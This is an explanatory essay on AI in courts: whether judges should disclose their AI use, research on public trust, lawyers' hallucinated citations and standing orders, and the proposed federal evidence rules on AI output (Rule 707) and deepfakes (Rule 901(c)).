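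Colombia's Constitutional Court went further in its 2024 ruling T-323, which said that judges must make clear where and how they have used generative AI. The ruling arose from a decision about an autistic boy's medical costs in which a Cartagena judge had quoted ChatGPT's answers.

Quebec's courts responded to a scandal over AI mainly by restricting how judges may use it. According to *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision Against You?* (Lee, 2026), the newspaper *La Presse* reported in March that a judge's decision cited fake cases generated by AI. The province's courts then jointly adopted guidelines that let judges use AI to revise or translate their own text and to find information within specified sources. Judges may not use it to analyze facts, assess evidence or draft reasons. Judges who follow these limits have much less to disclose, but litigants have to trust judges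 to follow them.

### What a party could do with the information

The basic argument for disclosure is that parties can't challenge an influence they don't know about. Judicial conduct rules already reflect this concern by limiting ex parte communications, in which someone communicates with the judge about a case without the other parties. These limits help ensure that judges base their rulings only on information and arguments in the record (Judicial Conduct Reporter, 2003).

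The American Bar Association's *Rule 2.9 Ex Parte Communications*, a model for state codes, lets a judge get written advice from a disinterested legal expert. The judge must first tell the parties who the expert is and what the advice will cover, and give them a chance to object and respond.

It isn't clear whether asking a chatbot a legal question falls under this rule. Its text refers to "the person to be consulted", which, read literally, excludes software. The *Annual Report to the Chief Judge and Chief Administrative Judge* (2025) of New York's Advisory Committee on Artificial Intelligence and the Courts includes ethics recommendations that quote the state's version of the expert rule in a passage on AI. Under these recommendations, judges should not use generative AI to investigate facts or supplement the evidence, and should not bring its output into a decision if that would amount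 to an ex parte communication. The recommendations don't specify when it would. The state's judicial ethics committee took no part in writing them.

Asking AI for a general account of negligence law is much like reading a textbook. If a judge describes the supermarket case and asks how the law applies, that is closer to phoning a professor, and the reasons for notifying the parties seem just as strong as they are for the call.

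Disclosure would help more with omissions than with false citations, which a party can attack without knowing where they came from, as the wife in the Georgia divorce did successfully. Suppose the shopper in the supermarket case loses, and the ruling never mentions the customer who warned the cashier. Judges don't have to discuss every witness, so the shopper can't tell whether the judge rejected the testimony or never saw it. If she knew that the judge had relied on an AI summary of the depositions, she could ask whether the tool could read the scanned one.

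This would be even more useful before the ruling. A judge could send an AI-generated chronology to both sides and give them a week to correct it. That would take the lawyers some time, and it wouldn't suit a bench memo that reveals her tentative views, but a list of dates reveals very little about what she thinks.

Arbel and Hoffman propose that courts treat a model's prediction of a missing contract term as "ordinary, contestable evidence". Parties can contest the prediction only if the judge shows it to them. Arbel and Hoffman also suggest that parties could agree in the contract on which model to use.

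### The comparison with law clerks

Judges don't tell the parties which paragraphs a law clerk drafted, and hardly anyone thinks they should. The model rule lets judges consult court staff without notifying the parties. The notes to Maine's version, Rule 2.9 of the Maine Code of Judicial Conduct, say that judges needn't disclose their communications with clerks or give notice of ordinary legal research. If AI does a clerk's work, it seems odd to require more disclosure for AI than for a clerk.

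But Maine's notes justify nondisclosure of research on the ground that parties "should reasonably anticipate" it. It is doubtful that parties should be expected to anticipate AI use. Kolmogorov Law's *Survey Finds 73 Percent of Californians Unaware Courts Use AI to Help Draft Rulings* (2026) reports on an online poll of 400 adults. A law firm's press release is weak evidence, but even if the true share were much lower, many litigants would still be unaware. This difference in expectations will shrink as people get used to AI in courts, and lawyers may already assume that judges use it.

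The comparison also fails because a clerk works for the court. A judge can ask her about conflicts of interest and keep her off a case, but an AI company may have a stake in a lawsuit that the judge is using its model to summarize.

Disclosure is also more useful for AI than for clerks. A party who knows which product the judge used can give it the same public filings and see what it leaves out, which nobody can do with a clerk. The results may vary, and the party would need a more detailed notice than "AI was used" to run this test. But publishing every prompt would expose the judge's unfinished thinking, as publishing clerks' memos would, and that is a good reason to keep both private. A sensible notice might name the tool and version, what it was used for, and who checked the result. It could leave out spellcheck and ordinary database searches.

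Ohio's judicial conduct rules suggest when judges could disclose their AI use. Under *Ohio Jud. Cond. R. 2.9*, judges tell the parties about a legal expert's advice after receiving it, because advance notice "would be unworkable in many situations". A judge could similarly disclose AI use in a sentence in the ruling. The parties would learn of it too late to prevent a mistake but in time to file a motion to reconsider.

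### Whether disclosure lowers trust

Fine, Berthelot and Marsh (2025) ran the most relevant large experiment, reported in *Public Perceptions of Judges' Use of AI Tools in Courtroom Decision-Making*. They recruited 1,800 Americans online, with roughly equal numbers of Black, Hispanic and white participants. Half read about a bail decision and half about a sentencing decision. Each person read one of three versions, in which the judge relied on expertise alone, expertise plus an AI tool, or the tool alone.

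| Average rating | Expertise only | Expertise plus AI | AI only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy (1 to 5) | 3.32 | 3.24 | 3.14 |
| Fairness of the process (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.35 | 3.21 |
| Words chosen to describe the judge (higher is more positive) | 7.20 | 5.59 | 1.41 |

The judge who combined AI with expertise scored 0.08 points lower on legitimacy, a small effect of about a fifth of a standard deviation. That probably understates the damage to the judge in the story, because most of the legitimacy questions were about judges in general. On the word test, which was about the story itself, the gap was about twice as large relative to the spread of answers. The judge who relied entirely on AI did far worse.

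Fine and colleagues' statistics only weakly support the claim in their abstract that Black participants showed greater trust in AI-assisted decisions and saw them as fairer. Black participants rated judges slightly higher overall (3.30 on legitimacy, against 3.21 for white and 3.19 for Hispanic participants), but that average includes the judge who used no AI. The drop in legitimacy ratings when a judge used AI did not differ significantly between the groups. The pattern of fairness ratings varied by group and by type of decision, and did not consistently favor AI.

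*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of public attitudes, describes other evidence of a group difference. In a 2024 US study by Kim and Peng, racial and ethnic minorities approved of AI judicial decisions more than the majority did, although people preferred human judges overall. That study was about AI making the decision, which JAIC's founders reject.

In *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026) told 264 participants that a human, an AI system or both together had made a legal decision. Full automation made decisions seem less fair, and they suggest that combining a human with AI may preserve trust. But a study of that size could easily miss an effect as small as the drop in legitimacy in the larger experiment.

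None of these studies compared judges who disclosed their AI use with judges who did not, so the best evidence on disclosure comes from other occupations. *Being honest about using AI can backfire on your credibility* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) summarizes 13 experiments with more than 5,000 people, in which those who disclosed using AI were trusted less. Students' trust in a professor fell by 16 percent when they learned he had used AI for grading, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*.

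*The transparency dilemma*, the underlying paper, reports in its abstract that disclosing AI use reduced trust whether the disclosure was voluntary or mandatory, so Braswell's preferred approach wouldn't avoid that loss. But trust fell further when a third party exposed the AI use.

A judge who worries about her reputation has to consider the chance that her AI use will be exposed if she doesn't disclose it. Suppose, for illustration, that disclosure would reduce trust in her by 10 points and exposure would reduce it by 25. Staying silent would then preserve more trust on average only if the chance of exposure is below 40 percent (10 ÷ 25). The chance is probably lower than that for most judges today, which helps explain why few disclose their AI use. But it may be rising. The New York State Bar Association's *AI and the Courts* already explains how to identify possible AI use in judicial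 opinions.

The courts as a whole have to weigh disclosure differently from an individual judge, because the exposure of one judge's undisclosed AI use also harms other judges. One scandal like Quebec's can make people suspicious of judges who have never used AI.

The penalty may also change over time. *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, a later paper, attributes the penalty to a sense that AI use departs from normal practice. That suggests a larger penalty for judges than for graphic designers, at least until AI-assisted rulings become ordinary. Experiments about judges could also vary the task, since people may not mind an AI transcript but object to an AI draft. Glavina's *How Much AI in Courts is Too Much?* presents the design of an experiment to find out how much AI use in courts citizens will accept.

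On this evidence, disclosure probably lowers trust a little, but that isn't a decisive objection to it. People who would trust a ruling less if they knew how the judge had prepared it may have a good reason, and courts shouldn't preserve their trust by keeping them uninformed.

### Closed meetings

Braswell wants JAIC's meetings closed so that judges will speak candidly. The National Center for State Courts similarly kept its interviews with 13 early adopters anonymous and confidential.

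There is a reasonable argument against the consortium's privacy, though nobody seems to have criticized it in print. Several hundred judges talking regularly may settle on shared habits, such as letting AI draft short rulings. Litigants would then be subject to a norm that no court had announced and nobody outside the judiciary had a chance to question. When a court adopts a written AI policy, people can at least criticize it.

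Closed JAIC meetings would matter less if judges disclosed their AI use in individual cases. Judges have always picked up habits from one another in private, and JAIC can't bind anyone. Most professional norms probably start this way. But outsiders can often see a judge's other habits in her courtroom or her opinions, while they can't tell that she prepared with AI unless she says so. Braswell favors closed meetings and opposes a duty to disclose, so the public would have to rely on what judges choose to say.

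Conduct rules allow most of what JAIC does. The *Code of Conduct for United States Judges* lets federal judges, including Braswell and Rodriguez, speak, teach and take part in other law-related activities. The American Bar Association's model rule also lets judges consult one another about a case, if they make reasonable efforts to avoid facts outside the record.

Discussing pending cases could cause problems in a group that mixes trial and appellate judges. Under a comment in Arizona's judicial conduct code (*Ariz. Co. Jud. Cond. 2.9*), judges are not to discuss a case with a judge who has appellate jurisdiction over it, or with one previously disqualified from hearing it. Louisiana has its own code, but the same problem could arise there. If a trial judge from the area Schlegel's court covers described a problem with AI in a pending case, Schlegel might be listening, and he might later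 hear the appeal. Members could agree not to discuss pending cases, since talking about tools and settings in general raises no such problem.

The founders also often discuss AI in public. The *AI Courts Conference Agenda* (2026) listed Schlegel on an October panel with the chief justice of Quebec's Superior Court, titled "How would judges like to be able to use AI?", which people could attend in person or remotely. But public panels tend to feature judges who are comfortable talking about AI, and JAIC exists partly for judges who are not comfortable doing so.

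Other groups hold private discussions but also keep a public record. The Court AI Implementers' Forum lists past topics, such as AI transcription and preparing staff for AI, on its website, according to the National Center for State Courts' *AI Implementers Forum*. The center published the main findings of its 13 interviews without naming the judges. New York's advisory committee, which includes lawyers, academics and legislators as well as judges, published its recommendations and the names of its members and several of its speakers.

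JAIC could publish a summary of each quarterly meeting, listing the topics, the practices that several judges supported and the points on which they disagreed. With 100 or more judges attending, a summary without names would reveal little about who said what. In a pop-in of ten, a detail about a judge's court might identify her, so JAIC could combine several pop-ins into one summary or leave them out.

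## Whether courts need new rules for lawyers' AI use and AI evidence

Judges also have to deal with AI in what other people file. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger sued an airline over a knee injury, and his lawyers' brief cited decisions that ChatGPT had made up. When a federal trial judge in Manhattan told the lawyers to produce the decisions, they filed text that ChatGPT had also made up. In June 2023 the judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

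Some judges reacted to the case by forbidding lawyers to use generative AI or requiring them to disclose its use. Schlegel opposed both kinds of order in a November 2023 open letter to his fellow judges, *A Call for Education Over Regulation*. He called them "unnecessary, duplicative" and warned of unintended consequences.

Schlegel mainly argues that lawyers already have to check what they file. In federal court, a lawyer who signs a brief certifies that she has made a reasonable inquiry and that existing law, or a serious argument for changing it, supports her position. The judge in *Mata* punished the lawyers under that rule. Schlegel told Smith and Sanders that lawyers have never had to disclose that a paralegal or first-year associate wrote a draft, because whoever signs it is responsible for it. The Louisiana Supreme Court agreed with him and sent the state's lawyers a letter reminding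 them of their existing duties.

A federal appeals court took a similar view in *Park v. Kim* (2024). It referred a lawyer for possible discipline for citing a nonexistent case from ChatGPT, and said that lawyers don't need a special AI rule to know that their filings must be accurate. *The Dawn of the “AI Judge”?* (Browning, 2025) cites the decision alongside *Mata*.

The comparison of AI with junior staff is more convincing when lawyers use AI than when judges do, because the other side can check a brief before the court relies on it.

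### The case for standing orders

A standing order applies to every case before a particular judge or court. Brantley Starr, a federal district judge in Texas, issued one of the first on generative AI in May 2023, just after the fake citations in *Mata* became national news. He required lawyers to certify either that AI would not draft any part of their filings or that a person would check any AI-drafted language against print reporters or a traditional legal database. He explained that AI tools invent quotations and citations, and that their programmers, unlike lawyers, have sworn no oath to the law or to a client.

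The best argument for an order like Starr's is that lawyers see it before they file anything, whereas a fine comes after the other side has spent time looking for cases that don't exist. One of Schlegel's podcast hosts said that most of the errors he reads about happen because lawyers wrongly assumed the AI had checked its cases. A certificate can correct that assumption in one sentence, and a lawyer who has signed it can hardly claim later that she didn't know.

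Starr's order is also easier to follow than a ban, because it lets lawyers use any tool if they check the result. The same host had just seen an order requiring lawyers to certify that they had not used AI at all, and wondered whether a spellchecker would count as AI.

But an order like this mostly repeats what a lawyer's signature already means, and someone who signs a brief without reading the cases may sign the certificate just as carelessly. When judges each issue their own orders, lawyers also have more requirements to track, which was the complaint that led Braswell to simplify her own court's practice standards. Disclosure has also become less informative, because when 62 percent of Texas lawyers use AI, a judge can learn very little about whether to trust a brief from the fact that AI was involved.

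Nobody seems to have tested whether lawyers file fewer fake citations with judges who have standing orders on AI. There is no official count of these orders, although law firms and legal publishers keep lists. Some courts have decided against them. Baker Botts' *Federal Evidence Rulemaking On AI Hits Pause* (2026) reports that Leonie Brinkema, a federal judge in Virginia, said in June 2026 that her courthouse had no plans for AI standing orders, but that lawyers who "ghost cite" cases should expect sanctions.

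Supporters of new rules can point to the number of fake citations courts still find. Axios reported that by July 2026 the researcher Damien Charlotin had identified more than 1,700 cases involving AI hallucinations. Ho and Martin's figure of more than 1,800, published a month later, probably comes from the same database. These counts include only errors that a court noticed and wrote about, so they don't establish what share of filings contain fake cases or whether that share is growing. Still, three years of fines and bad publicity have not ended the problem. In June 2026 a federal judge in Mississippi punished four lawyers and canceled a civil trial because both sides had cited invented cases.

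### An hour of compulsory training

The continuing errors persuaded Schlegel that every lawyer should have to take an hour of training on AI. "I thought the hallucinations would stop by now," he told Smith and Sanders in March 2026. Most states already require lawyers to take continuing education courses. Schlegel wants the hour to cover the risks and benefits of AI, along with some of the tools and their settings. He expects the technology to change enough to justify another hour the following year.

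His 2023 letter called for education over regulation, and he still opposes bans and disclosure orders. His position has changed only in that he no longer expects lawyers to educate themselves.

An hour-long course would probably help lawyers who think a chatbot looks up cases in a database. It would do less for lawyers who know the risk but file without checking because the deadline is tonight. These lawyers may account for a growing share of the errors, since ignorance is a less believable excuse now than it was in 2023.

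The training also wouldn't reach self-represented litigants, who file most of the error-filled papers Patton described in Cook County. A short warning on the court's filing page would be more likely to reach them, and they need it more than lawyers do because they may never have heard of the duty to check. Courts would also be asking more of lawyers than most courts ask of judges.

### Rule 707 and the test for experts

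Lawyers also offer AI output as evidence. A judge can catch a false citation by looking up the law, but has no similar reference for checking a program's finding that two voices match or that a set of accounts is honest.

The Federal Rules of Evidence already have a test for human experts. Under Rule 702, the side calling an expert must show that it is more likely than not that:

1. her knowledge will help the jury (or the judge, if there is no jury);
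2. she has based her testimony on sufficient facts or data;
3. she reached it by reliable principles and methods;
4. her opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

When an expert relies on AI, the expert and, in effect, the AI both have to meet this test. But a party might offer AI output without an expert. In *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, Furman (2026) gives the example of a facial recognition match presented by someone who "pressed the button" and has no idea how the system works. Jesse Furman is the federal judge who chairs the committee, which drafts changes to the evidence rules. The committee wasn't sure that Rule 702 covers such a witness. The hearsay rule, the usual objection to secondhand statements, probably doesn't help either, because it exists to let the other side cross-examine whoever made the statement, and nobody can cross-examine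 a program.

Proposed Rule 707 would close this gap. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* reprints the version released for public comment in 2025. Under that version, if a party offers machine-generated evidence without an expert, and the evidence would otherwise require expert testimony, it would have to pass the same four-part test. The output of "simple scientific instruments" would be exempt.

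### An accounting report with no accountant

Steptoe's *AI in the Courtroom* describes a hypothetical fraud trial in which the defense offers a forensic accounting report by an AI system trained on millions of financial records. The report concludes that the government's theory doesn't fit the data. Suppose the only witness who can introduce it is an office manager, who uploaded the company's ledgers and printed the result.

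At present, according to the National Law Review, a party offering such a report usually has to show only that it is relevant and authentic. The report is plainly relevant. To authenticate it, the defense needs enough evidence for a reasonable juror to find that it is what the defense says it is, which is a low standard. The judge might never hold a hearing on whether the software can tell honest accounts from dishonest ones. The prosecutor could cross-examine the manager about this, but the manager wouldn't know the answers.

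Under Rule 707, the judge would have to consider questions like these before the jury saw the report:

- Does the report deal with the disputed transactions, or only with the company's accounts in general?
- Did the manager upload all the ledgers, and did the training records include companies like this one?
- Has anyone independent of the developer tested the software on accounts already known to be honest or fraudulent, and how often was it wrong?
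- Was the software suited to this task, and does it give the same answer when someone runs it again?

The manager couldn't answer most of these, so the judge would probably exclude the report unless the defense found someone who could. In this example, the rule makes things harder for a criminal defendant. Civil liberties groups such as the ACLU are more concerned about prosecutors using AI evidence without experts, a problem the ACLU told the committee already exists. The rule would apply to both sides, but the government can usually afford an expert more easily.

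The committee's revised draft of May 2026 would increase the need for an expert. It says admissibility "ordinarily requires" an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. A judge could rely on other proof, such as convincing validation tests, only in exceptional circumstances. The party offering the evidence would also have to give the other side reasonable notice.

The rule would require an expert even though it covers evidence offered without one, because the expert could persuade the judge before trial and then never appear in front of the jury. The jury would see the accounting report with no witness to question about it. The draft note acknowledges this concern and suggests that the judge warn jurors not to assume the output is reliable just because a machine produced it. In practice, a party that has already paid for an expert will often want her to testify, and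 Rule 702 would then apply as it does now. The new rule's main effect might be to leave parties with no reason to avoid Rule 702.

### What lawyers disliked about it

The proposal has moved slowly through the judiciary's rulemaking system. The advisory committee reports to the Standing Committee on Rules of Practice and Procedure, and changes that both committees approve then go to the Judicial Conference, the Supreme Court and Congress.

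| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| May 2, 2025 | Advisory committee votes 8–1 to seek public comment, with the Justice Department dissenting |
| June 10, 2025 | Standing Committee approves publication |
| August 15, 2025 | Comment period opens |
| January 15 and 29, 2026 | Advisory committee holds public hearings |
| February 16, 2026 | Comment period closes, after more than 70 written comments |
| May 7, 2026 | Advisory committee discusses a revised draft and postpones action |
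| June 3–4, 2026 | Standing Committee meets |
| October 15, 2026 | Advisory committee meets in Boston and hears from technical experts |

Five witnesses spoke at the first hearing. Bloomberg Law's *Draft Courts Rule on AI-Created Evidence Draws Lawyers’ Scrutiny* (2026) reports that lawyers were skeptical. The second hearing had 15 speaking slots, including slots for the ACLU and the American Association for Justice (AAJ), which represents trial lawyers.

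Most commenters thought "machine-generated" covered too much. AAJ (2026) doubted that courts would apply the rule consistently, and argued that a Google Maps search result is very different from a thermometer reading, the committee's example of a simple instrument. According to the law firm Proskauer, AAJ also worried about location data and surveillance footage, which courts now admit routinely.

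The revised draft replaces "machine-generated" with "artificial intelligence". Following a 2020 federal law, it defines AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. This definition excludes an ordinary security camera but covers the arrival time on a map app, which is a prediction. A judge could still exempt the arrival time from the rule because no one would need an expert to testify to it, but the parties might have to argue about it first.

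Criminal defense lawyers had almost the opposite worry. Their national association, NACDL (2026), objected that by assuming evidence will be admitted without an expert, the published text creates a way to admit it. The committee seems to have taken this objection seriously, since the revised draft presumes that an expert is necessary.

Some witnesses and commenters wanted the rule to have its own standards. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Hearing Schedule and Testimony Packet* (2026) for the first hearing includes the argument that judges shouldn't have to translate "the vocabulary of human expert witnesses" into terms that fit models and algorithms. The drawback is that courts would then apply one test to accounting software if an expert presented it and another to the same software if the office manager did.

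The Justice Department argued that Rule 702 already covers AI evidence and that the proposed Rule 707 was aimed at a speculative future need. If the department is right about Rule 702, prosecutors should expect to meet its test whenever they offer AI output without an expert, and Rule 707 would add very little to their burden. Others feared that Rule 707 would cause side disputes over training data and error rates, a concern that LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) lists among the main criticisms. Some of these disputes would be worthwhile, because a jury can now hear an AI system's conclusion when nobody has asked about its error rate.

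### Whether the project is dead

The advisory committee decided on May 7 not to act on Rule 707. At the suggestion of the Standing Committee's chair, James Dever, it chose to have technology experts examine the draft in the fall. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Furman thought getting the rule right was worth a one-year delay. Proskauer says the Standing Committee made the decision in June, but Furman's report to the June meeting lists AI among its "information items", separately from the proposals on which the advisory committee wanted action.

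By November, Law360 was reporting that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the AI project. It attributed this to concerns about burdens on litigators, rulemaking's slow pace relative to the technology's, and the difficulty of defining AI. The committee's papers from May describe a pause for further study but don't commit the committee to a rule. The fall meeting was meant partly to help the committee decide whether any amendment was necessary. The Standing Committee next meets on January 5, 2027, according to PolicyRisk's *Watch-Only Meeting on Court Evidence Rules Set for May*.

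The committee agreed in May that if it revives the proposal, the revised draft will need another round of public comment. If the Standing Committee approved publication in mid-2027, the rule would take effect in December 2029 at the earliest under the usual schedule. By then, lawyers may be offering kinds of AI evidence that nobody mentioned at the hearings. That is a reason to write the rule in general terms, as the four-part test already is, and it gives the committee less reason to spend another year defining AI.

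### The deepfake proposal

Rule 707 covers evidence that everyone agrees came from AI. A separate draft, Rule 901(c), covers recordings, images and documents that one side says are genuine and the other says are deepfakes.

Suppose a warehouse worker sues over a fall and offers a phone video of it, and the company says the video is fake. At present, testimony from a coworker who saw the fall would usually be enough to get the video admitted. Under the draft, the company would first need evidence from which a reasonable person could find that generative AI had fabricated the video. Calling it a deepfake would not be enough. If the company met that burden, the worker would have to convince the judge that the video was more likely than not authentic. One sentence in Furman's report puts this second burden on the party challenging the evidence, but the draft's text clearly puts it on the party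 offering it.

The draft note says that a knowledgeable witness's testimony would not ordinarily be enough at the second stage, because she may honestly believe that a fake is real. That reasoning makes sense for a coworker who only recognizes the worker's face in the video, but less sense for one who filmed it. Stanford's Starling Lab (2026) describes how judges could draw this distinction without a new rule, by refusing to let a witness authenticate a recording unless she was at the scene.

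The committee has held back mainly because federal judges have seen few deepfake disputes. The Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research agency, surveyed federal trial-level judges in January 2026 and got 931 replies, a 45 percent response rate. Fifteen judges, or 1.6 percent, said a litigant had challenged a photograph, video or recording as a deepfake, and most of them had seen it only once.

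The survey couldn't count fakes that nobody challenged. Brinsa describes a federal case in Texas in which an informant gave the government fabricated audiovisual material convincing enough to get someone indicted. The government later had the case dismissed without explanation, and the truth came out in open court only when a judge sentenced the informant for obstruction. The case shows that a fabrication can lead to an indictment before anyone tests it, although nobody has established that generative AI produced the material.

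At the October meeting, Shira Anderson of OpenAI told the committee that she did not expect there to be a scientific method for detecting AI images in the future. Devin Norder of Meta said that people can't tell media made by recent models from real media. Both have worked on systems for labeling AI content, which become more valuable if detection fails, but both speakers also have relevant expertise.

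If they are right, the first stage of the draft rule may be the harder one. To prove fabrication, the company in the warehouse case would need evidence beyond the picture itself, such as missing metadata, an unexplained edit or the absence of the original file. Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts the committee's rules, has proposed listing facts like these in the note. But the original file is on the worker's phone, so the company would have to ask for it early. A speaker at the American Bar Association's technology conference warned that "everybody will have to expert up", even in an average employment discrimination case, according to the ABA Journal.

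The committee never planned to adopt its draft of Rule 901(c) immediately. It said in May that it aimed to polish the wording and keep the draft ready in case deepfakes became common. Shelving Rule 901(c) would therefore change much less than shelving Rule 707, provided that someone keeps the draft up to date.

### What judges can do in the meantime

Federal judges can already hold pretrial hearings on whether evidence is reliable or authentic, and can exclude evidence if its risk of misleading the jury substantially outweighs its value. Audrey Mitchell, a law student writing for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, suggests using standing orders to schedule hearings on deepfake claims and to keep baseless claims away from the jury. Such an order seems more useful than one about lawyers' drafting, because it gives the parties a procedure they might not otherwise get before trial.

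JAIC could help judges learn from each other's experience with AI evidence and standing orders. If the 400 or so judges who have signed up were like those in the survey, about six of them would have dealt with a deepfake challenge. A judge facing her first one may have no colleague in her courthouse who has handled one, but she could probably find a consortium member who has and ask how the hearing went, how long it took and what files the judge ordered the parties to produce. Members could also compare their standing orders and discuss whether people obey them. State judges may have even more to share. Brinsa notes that a Virginia state judge described family cases as a hotbed for fabricated images, and neither the federal rules nor the federal survey covers those cases.

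Advice from colleagues doesn't bind judges the way a rule does. Two judges who attend the same pop-in can still treat the same accounting software differently, and a lawyer preparing for trial won't know what either of them heard. The rules committee published its drafts, took comments from people the rules would affect, and questioned employees of AI companies in an open meeting. JAIC's meetings are closed and exclude vendors, so its members have to learn elsewhere how a product works.

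Judges would also have to be careful about discussing particular products. If a judge told a colleague that a facial recognition system had performed badly in her courtroom, and he had a pending case about the same system, he would have learned a fact that neither side in his case could answer. She could safely tell him which questions she had asked about the system's error rate, and he could then ask the parties those questions.
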